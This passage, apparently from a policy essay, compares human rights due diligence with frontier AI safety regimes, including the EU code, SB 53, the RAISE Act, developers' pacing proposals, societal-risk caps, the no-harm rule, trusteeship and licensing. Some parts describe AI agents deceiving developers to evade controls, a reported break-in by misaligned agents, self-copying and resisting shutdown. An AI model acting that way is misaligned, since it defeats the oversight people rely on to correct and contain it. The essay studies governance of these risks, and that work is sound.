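The EU's AI Act made some of these promises compulsory. It places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and supplying the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets the code's standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

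Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also consider dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for other systemic risks. But each signatory decides whether any of these dangers is systemic for a particular model. A developer can therefore conclude after a first look that discrimination needs no further work, but it can't skip its bioweapons assessment.

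This ranking caused a dispute during the drafting. The March 2025 draft had put fundamental rights on a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, and so did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They had a good textual argument, because the Act lists protecting fundamental rights as one of its purposes and mentions those rights in its definition of systemic risk. On this view, a code that helps companies comply with the Act should not make part of that definition nearly optional.

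The best reply also relies on the Act, which counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models. Even a small, crude program can discriminate against job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for hiring tools. This reply is reasonable for hiring, although the maker of a hiring tool may be unable to correct a bias in a model it did not train. It is weaker for mass surveillance, which gets easier as models become better at reading and connecting millions of messages.

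### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments, including those of models they use only internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft.

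The definition gives developers a firm minimum for severity, which the UN Guiding Principles lack, but it doesn't say how probable a "material" risk has to be. It treats a danger to 51 people and a danger to everyone as the same kind of risk. It also leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time. If a chatbot encouraged 60 users to kill themselves in separate conversations, SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophe because each conversation would be a separate incident, although a human rights assessor would be concerned after the first.

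New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have covered harm to 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage, but amendments in 2026 brought the text close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

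Both laws identify the models they cover by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Near misses are another gap. California requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve an actual death, injury or other harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported.

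| | What triggers the duty | Owed to | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A risk the company considers intolerable | No one who can enforce it | The company | Loss of reputation |
| Companies' frameworks | A dangerous capability | No one who can enforce it, unless a law applies | Mainly staff, with some invited outsiders | Whatever the company decides |
| EU Act and code | A model with systemic risk | EU authorities | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
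| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties also depending on revenue | California | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | New York | The financial regulator's AI office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In both US states, only the state can bring a case, so a person injured by a model has to rely on ordinary liability law.

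California can also fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Penalizing developers for breaking their own commitments also rewards vague ones. A developer that says it "may consider" pausing training when a model passes a particular test can almost never violate that commitment, even if it would have violated a promise to pause. To correct this, a law has to prescribe some of the framework's content, as the European code does.

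All three laws rest mainly on the state's authority to protect the public from dangerous products. Human rights law gives states a duty to use that authority, but California's legislators did not need that duty in order to act.

### Do the developers cite the UN Guiding Principles?

Google's company-wide human rights policy commits it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to upholding the standards in the UN Guiding Principles. But Google DeepMind's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are not based on that policy. A Google employee could therefore apply one set of norms when handling a request for a user's data and another when deciding whether to release a model that might help make a weapon.

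Anthropic and OpenAI explain their safety policies in terms of catastrophic risk and severe harm rather than human rights. Anthropic did draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 2023, when it wrote the first published "constitution" for Claude, the set of principles it uses to train the model. But that constitution concerned how Claude should answer people and did not require Anthropic to consult anyone or provide a remedy.

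### The two processes side by side

A developer could run human rights due diligence and a safety framework with many of the same staff, because the steps correspond fairly closely.

| Step | Human rights due diligence | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Respect all internationally recognised rights | Keep certain catastrophic risks acceptably low |
| Finding the danger | Ask whose rights the company may affect, and consult them | Test models for listed capabilities |
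| Setting priorities | Start with the most severe harms | Act when a model reaches a threshold |
| Responding | Stop causing or contributing to harm, and use leverage over others | Add safeguards and security, or delay the model |
| Tracking | Use indicators and feedback from affected people | Repeat tests, monitor use and investigate incidents |
| Reporting | Give outsiders enough to judge the response | Publish frameworks and risk reports, often with redactions |
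| Remedy | Help repair the harm | Usually none |

The safety framework is better at the third step, because it sets in advance which findings should make staff stop. Due diligence is better at the second and last steps, where it involves the people who might be hurt. Combining them might mean keeping the capability tests but asking the public how much risk a threshold should allow. That would also supply the stated risk limit that SaferAI found missing.

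The guidance that Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2022 already covered both human rights and catastrophic risk. They added steps for each to the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology cycle of mapping, measuring, managing and governing risks, and used excerpts from UN publications for the human rights part.

They gave several reasons for treating the subjects together. Harms to individuals can become a catastrophe when they accumulate or happen to many people at once, as when a model that runs many services fails in all of them. Catastrophes also tend to hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing them is partly about fairness. They also argued that an AI system that shares human values should protect human rights. The fairness argument works well for a pandemic or a long blackout but less well for extinction, because extinction would kill everyone.

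Barrett and colleagues also recommended that developers at least document how they looked for a harm and what they did, so that someone can check, when they can't yet measure its probability or size. This fits due diligence, which judges a company largely by its conduct. But a company can document every step carefully and still release a model that is too dangerous.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

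In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and this could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

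His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

OpenAI also began inviting outsiders in. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But companies can limit what outsiders tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. That is much better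 than having only the company's word, but readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic delayed starting training on its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

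Amodei's moral argument is mostly about consequences. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so stopping would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. But he also thinks rushing might cause a disaster, and that spending a year or two on safety research would greatly reduce that danger. Someone who rejected human rights could accept all of this. Separately, he makes a democratic claim, that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. Slowing down gives society time to have that say, but someone would still have to decide who gets to speak and whether a company has to listen.

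Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may still be right about the danger, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the pace of AI development.

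On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where this limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

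Their moral claim is stronger than Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases the limits on individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender that control. This rules out trading control for any benefit, as a right usually does, and resembles the right of peoples to determine their political status. But a right belongs to someone who can invoke it, and the proposal gives a citizen no way to stop OpenAI if she thinks it is about to give away her share of control.

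To measure capability, OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss and perplexity are:

*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*perplexity* = e^*loss*

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and at one in four it would have a perplexity of 4. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

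Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The companies measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at breaking into computers. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity alone to push companies in that direction.

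He made a narrower moral claim than Altman and Brockman. He wrote that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because nobody can yet be sure that AI systems share their makers' aims. This precaution would no longer be needed if researchers solved the alignment problem. Altman and Brockman's claim might still hold, because people could object to handing over their future even to a perfectly safe system.

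## What other foundations could corporate duties have?

The developers' own arguments for slowing down do not depend on the UN Guiding Principles, but they contain little that an outsider could enforce. Regulators, diplomats and companies have developed at least four other bases for duties about rare disasters: a maximum allowed frequency for accidents that kill many people, a state's duty not to harm its neighbours, a trustee's duty of loyalty, and a duty to ask permission before exposing other people to danger.

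### A cap on deaths in one event

Regulators of hazardous industry distinguish *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person will die in a given year, from *societal risk*, the chance that one event will kill many people. A chemical plant in a desert and one beside a city could pose the same individual risk to their nearest neighbours, but an explosion beside the city would kill far more people.

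*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

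Engineers show societal risk on an FN-curve, which plots how often per year an accident might kill *N* or more people (*F*) against *N*. A regulator can draw a limit on the chart, and a site fails if any part of its curve is above that limit. HSE fixed one point on the limit by saying that an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more frequent than 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE based that number on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not on a theory of rights. Ministers had decided, after improvements there and debate in Parliament, that the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal.

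The same guidance extended the criterion to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

*F* = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ *N*)

The yearly chance of an accident that killed 5,000 people could then be no more than 1 in 500,000, and the limit for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because HSE meant the criterion for major industrial sites and doubted that it would suit even the risk of a dam bursting.

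The illustration does show how far individual and societal risk can differ. If a technology has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk is at the edge of what HSE considers broadly acceptable, but the technology exceeds the extended societal limit by a factor of 800,000.

### What is a limit worth if no one can measure against it?

Natural risks would fail this test, since an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. And 800 billion years is more than 50 times the age of the universe, so no developer could run a model long enough to show that it complied.

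Engineers usually estimate the chance of very rare accidents by combining the failure rates of parts they can test. By this method, a developer could meet the limit with three independent safeguards that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, because all three would fail together only once in a trillion years. But a model skilled enough to defeat one safeguard might be able to defeat all of them. If the safeguards always failed together, the true chance would be 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 80 million times the limit.

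The limit still has some value in argument, because a developer could no longer defend its model merely by calling the chance of extinction tiny. Even a one-in-a-million chance is far too high by the standard Britain set for chemical plants. As a binding rule, though, the limit would either stop all frontier development or lead governments to ignore it. Neither careful nor careless companies would meet it.

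A frequency limit would be more useful for smaller disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework from Elon Musk's company xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage but gives no probability. HSE's formula would set the limit for 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year. Evidence about escapes and misuse could show whether a developer was plausibly within that limit, though the estimate would be rough.

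Someone would have to set the numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the numerical limits used in nuclear power and aviation with the capability thresholds that frontier AI developers mostly rely on. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can settle how often a high-risk AI system should be allowed to fail, and calls for public deliberation. Its examples are systems for tasks such as emergency response, for which there is no accident record. The argument is at least as strong for a catastrophe that has never happened.

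HSE's practical method may be more useful than its number. Its guidance suggests that a company ask what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it. The company should start with recognised good practice, whatever its risk estimate, and adopt any further reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could list every feasible way to contain its agents and explain why it rejected any of them, without estimating the probability of extinction.

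A developer would need to estimate a measure's benefit only if it rejected the measure because of the cost. Suppose better containment would cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion, preventing eight expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value of about £1.65 million per death, the benefit would be £13.2 million a year. The guidance mentions a suggestion that companies should pay up to ten times the benefit, or £132 million a year. A developer that estimated a much smaller benefit could refuse, so an inspector would need to check the estimate.

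This approach deals well with unidentified victims. HSE assesses the danger to a *hypothetical person*, such as someone who lives at a fixed distance from a plant, so it can assess the risk before anyone lives there. The duty to control a risk usually falls on whoever creates it, which would include a developer whose agents act against instructions. But the societal criterion applies to each site separately, so five developers could each create the full amount of risk it allows. The approach also gives the people exposed no remedy, so they have to rely on the regulator to act.

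### A state's duty not to harm its neighbours

A British regulator has no authority over a plant in France, even if an accident there would kill people in Kent. The no-harm rule in international law addresses such dangers by requiring a state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter were causing damage in the US state of Washington. The tribunal held that Canada had to ensure the smelter operated consistently with Canada's obligations.

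The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified the rule in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). They expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Nothing in the UN Guiding Principles deals as directly with unlikely but disastrous harm, which is the central difficulty of catastrophic AI risk.

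In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that whether a risk is significant depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. An unlikely disaster can therefore be a significant risk when an equally unlikely minor accident would not be. New evidence about probability can change the result of this test, but not a ranking by severity alone. The Commission set no numerical threshold. It judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government could not escape the duty by accepting a developer's careless underestimate.

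The state must exercise due diligence, taking more care when the possible harm is greater, but it does not have to guarantee safety. If other countries complain, the state bears more of the burden of proof than they do on whether it took proper care.

This would give people abroad some representation. If a Californian developer planned a dangerous model, Kenya could ask the United States to consult it as a country the model might harm, but Kenya could not veto the model. Americans would gain nothing directly from the rule, because it covers only harm in other countries.

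However, the articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover an accidental explosion of the stockpile, but not a decision to use the weapons in war. By analogy, an attack by someone who downloaded a model would probably fall outside the articles, while an AI system escaping control would be closer to the accidental explosion.

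Even an escape might not qualify, because the harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity. An AI agent does damage by sending instructions to other computers, not through a physical property like the chemistry of explosives. A government could reply that a power station shutting down is physical enough. The Commission gave some support to a broad reading when it declined to list the covered activities, partly because technology would soon make any list out of date.

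The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject, recalled in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. The underlying duty of prevention does have firm support in environmental law. In August 2025 the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, repeated the articles' wording on low-probability disasters for areas outside any country, such as the high seas, and added long-term effects. Its resolution concerns only the environment. An article in Just Security argued that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents, but this is not settled.

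The rule can reach a company only through national law. Under the articles, a state must require prior authorization for a hazardous activity, assess the risk before deciding, and act if the operator breaks the conditions, ending the authorization if necessary. A developer would have a duty to obtain a licence and comply with it. A state that neglects its own obligations is itself at fault. After a 1986 accident at the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, for example, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

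A national court could also impose a duty on companies. A Dutch judge, for example, could treat the articles as evidence of what a careful company should do, as Dutch judges did with the UN Guiding Principles in the Shell case. But unless legislators or judges acted, the company would owe nothing under the no-harm rule. Other governments would also have trouble enforcing the rule against the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, because neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

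### A trustee for humanity

Some developers have already accepted a duty to everyone, at least in words. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a child's inheritance, must put someone else's interests before their own. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust that shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board.

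Trusteeship fits extinction well in one respect, because a trustee can act for people not yet born or for a purpose that belongs to nobody, so there is no need to name a future person whom extinction would wrong. Trustees must also be prudent. A trustee who staked a child's entire inheritance on one investment would act wrongly even if it paid off, and worse still if the trustee kept most of the profit. A developer that risks humanity's survival for a commercial lead is open to the same criticism.

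Humanity cannot sue a bad trustee the way a child can after growing up. For charities, the law usually addresses this problem by letting a public official sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and in 2025 they obtained safety commitments before letting the company restructure. Their oversight provides real leverage, but it depends on two elected officials who answer to American voters.

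Ordinary people have much weaker powers over the companies' boards. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance. In 2023, Anthropic said that its trust could be enforced by the company and by some large, long-standing shareholders. People who bear the same risk but own no shares, such as a fisherman in Senegal, would have no claim.

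A company whose charter makes it humanity's trustee also decides what humanity needs. It could sincerely conclude that humanity is safest if the company wins the AI race, and its duty would then be to move faster. A rival without such a charter would have no duty as a trustee. Legislators could partly correct this by making every frontier developer a trustee and appointing an independent guardian with the right to see the developers' evidence and sue them. But the guardian would still need a standard for how much risk is prudent.

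### Permission from the public

Volker Türk objected in September 2026 that no company should decide alone which risks other people must accept. If he is right, even a wise and loyal trustee lacks the authority to proceed. The developer's duty would be to get permission from an institution that can speak for the people exposed.

Requiring permission makes responsibility unusually simple to establish, because a company that trains a dangerous model without it has breached its duty even if nothing goes wrong. Nobody has to prove that the company caused a harm or should have foreseen a particular misuse. The requirement also lets the public make choices that experts might think mistaken. HSE accepted that society may reject some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", and that an activity may be intolerable if the public remains unconvinced by controls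 that experts consider adequate.

A permission-based system can use licences, which a regulator grants case by case, or red lines, which no regulator may let anyone cross. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, wants both. It asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and it proposes a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

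The campaign does not endorse a particular list but gives examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human authorization or continuing to run when people have lost control and need to shut it down. Participants in its workshops repeatedly raised the same six subjects:

- weapons of mass destruction
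- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety.

It is easier to agree on which subjects need a line than on where to draw it. For example, one such line would forbid the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit new software flaws faster than defenders can keep up. To enforce it, governments would have to decide how far defenders may fall behind, and whose repairs to count when measuring this.

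The campaign's historical examples are only partly encouraging. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but AI models would be harder to account for because a model's weights can fit on a few hard drives. The campaign also points out that smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on AI might leave out the countries that build frontier models.

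Governments have moved slowly. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no agreement existed four months before the campaign's deadline. The practices the EU has banned all concern the use of AI on people, not what a system can do. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A week later, technology companies instead signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres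 wanted a global framework within a year, a timeline that would run well past the campaign's deadline.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid global progress may be politically feasible only after a crisis. Countries have improved safety in many industries after crises, but waiting for one is a poor plan when it might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

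Public opinion may favour stricter limits on AI than governments do, at least in the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, would prohibit superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Its organisers published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from the campaign itself, and Americans cannot give permission on behalf of people in other countries.

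The main weakness of public authorization is that it doesn't establish the consent of the people at risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists such consent as one way to make a risk acceptable, but a licence shows only that an institution agreed. If a Californian agency approved a model, people in Nairobi would still not have consented. Even a world parliament could outvote a minority that refused the risk, and human rights exist partly to protect minorities from such votes. The institution would also have to work with the same disputed probabilities as the company, though it would have less reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

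Companies could also use a licence as an excuse. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has already rejected that excuse for arms exporters. An AI developer should likewise treat permission as necessary but not sufficient, and stop if it learns something the regulator did not know.

### Combining a foundation with rights

Each approach fails at a different point:

| | Probability | Victims | Responsibility | Remedy |
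|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal-risk limit | A number, but impossible to verify for extinction | Anyone who might be exposed | Whoever creates the hazard | A regulator can stop the activity |
| No-harm rule | Covers unlikely disasters, without a number | People in other countries, through their governments | The state, which must regulate the company | Claims between states |
| Trusteeship | What a prudent trustee would accept | Everyone, including future people | Only companies that accept the role | Mostly officials and shareholders |
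| Public authorization | Whatever risk the institution accepts | People the institution represents | Any developer that needs permission | Refusing or withdrawing permission |

Regulators can combine these foundations with rights, as HSE has done for decades. HSE says one of its criteria starts from individuals' "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". It uses this criterion to set an upper limit on risk, above which it would normally rule out an activity whatever the benefits. Below that limit, it mainly compares costs with benefits, and it expects good practice at every level of risk. HSE can therefore recognise a right to protection without treating every smaller risk as a violation.

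**An extra step in due diligence** would be the smallest change to the UN Guiding Principles. After identifying the harms its model might cause, a developer would pick out any that credible evidence suggests could lead to mass death. Those would go through a separate process with fixed tests, thresholds at which work must stop, and outsiders who judge the results. The developer would rank the other harms by severity as usual.

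Suppose a model gives novices instructions for making a virus and also leaks users' medical records. If the developer ranked risks only by severity, the virus could stay at the top of the list indefinitely. With the extra step, the developer would give the virus risk its own staff and stopping rule, and the privacy team could repair the leak. The UN working group could recommend this step in guidance without asking governments to renegotiate the principles. But guidance would not bind the developer, which would still decide what counted as credible unless a law gave that decision to someone else.

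**Separate regimes** would leave catastrophic risk to a safety regulator with the power to license models and enforce red lines. Human rights due diligence would still cover everything else, and human rights would also limit what the regulator could do. A state that restricts privacy, for example, generally needs a legal basis and must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

If the regulator ordered developers to keep every conversation for five years to catch people planning biological attacks, a court could ask whether software could flag the few dangerous requests and let developers delete the rest. The same test would apply to inspections of data centres and to background checks on users, which could expose a dissident to her government.

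Proportionality has a weakness when the risk is extinction, because almost any intrusion looks small beside eight billion deaths. If mentioning extinction were enough to justify a measure, a government could justify reading everyone's messages. Courts would have to ask how much each measure reduced the danger, and some protections, such as the ban on torture, should never be weighed against the risk.

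### The case against merging them

People who investigate discrimination and people who test models for weapons knowledge have different skills, and a combined process might do both jobs badly. A due diligence team could treat a fixed threshold as just one more factor to consider. The catastrophic-risk step could also take money and senior attention that the team needs for welfare claimants and job applicants, which many human rights advocates feared in 2023.

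The two processes also need different amounts of secrecy. Due diligence depends on telling affected people what the company found and asking for their views. A team that has discovered how a model could help make a pathogen should tell very few people. An office that handled both might become too secretive about bias or too open about weapons.

Merging the two could also reduce political support for both. Some governments that reject human rights scrutiny may still accept an agreement to keep AI systems under control, since losing control would endanger their own officials too. They might reject the same agreement if it included human rights provisions. Reopening the UN Guiding Principles to add catastrophic risk could threaten the consensus that John Ruggie spent six years building, and some governments might use the opportunity to weaken the rest of the text.

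Advocates of merging human rights and safety duties can reply that most dangers don't belong clearly to one category or the other. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital violates patients' rights and shows that its developer's containment has failed. Separate offices for rights and safety might each leave the case to the other, or reach opposite conclusions about releasing the model.

That is a good reason for the offices to share incident reports, but not to merge. Separate regimes with rights as a limit are the better design for extinction risk, because a strict stopping rule is easier to protect when it is not one factor among many. The extra step in due diligence would still be worth adding where there is no safety regulator. Where both offices exist, either should be able to block a release. A model that passed every test for weapons and escape could then still be blocked because it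 would help a government identify its critics.
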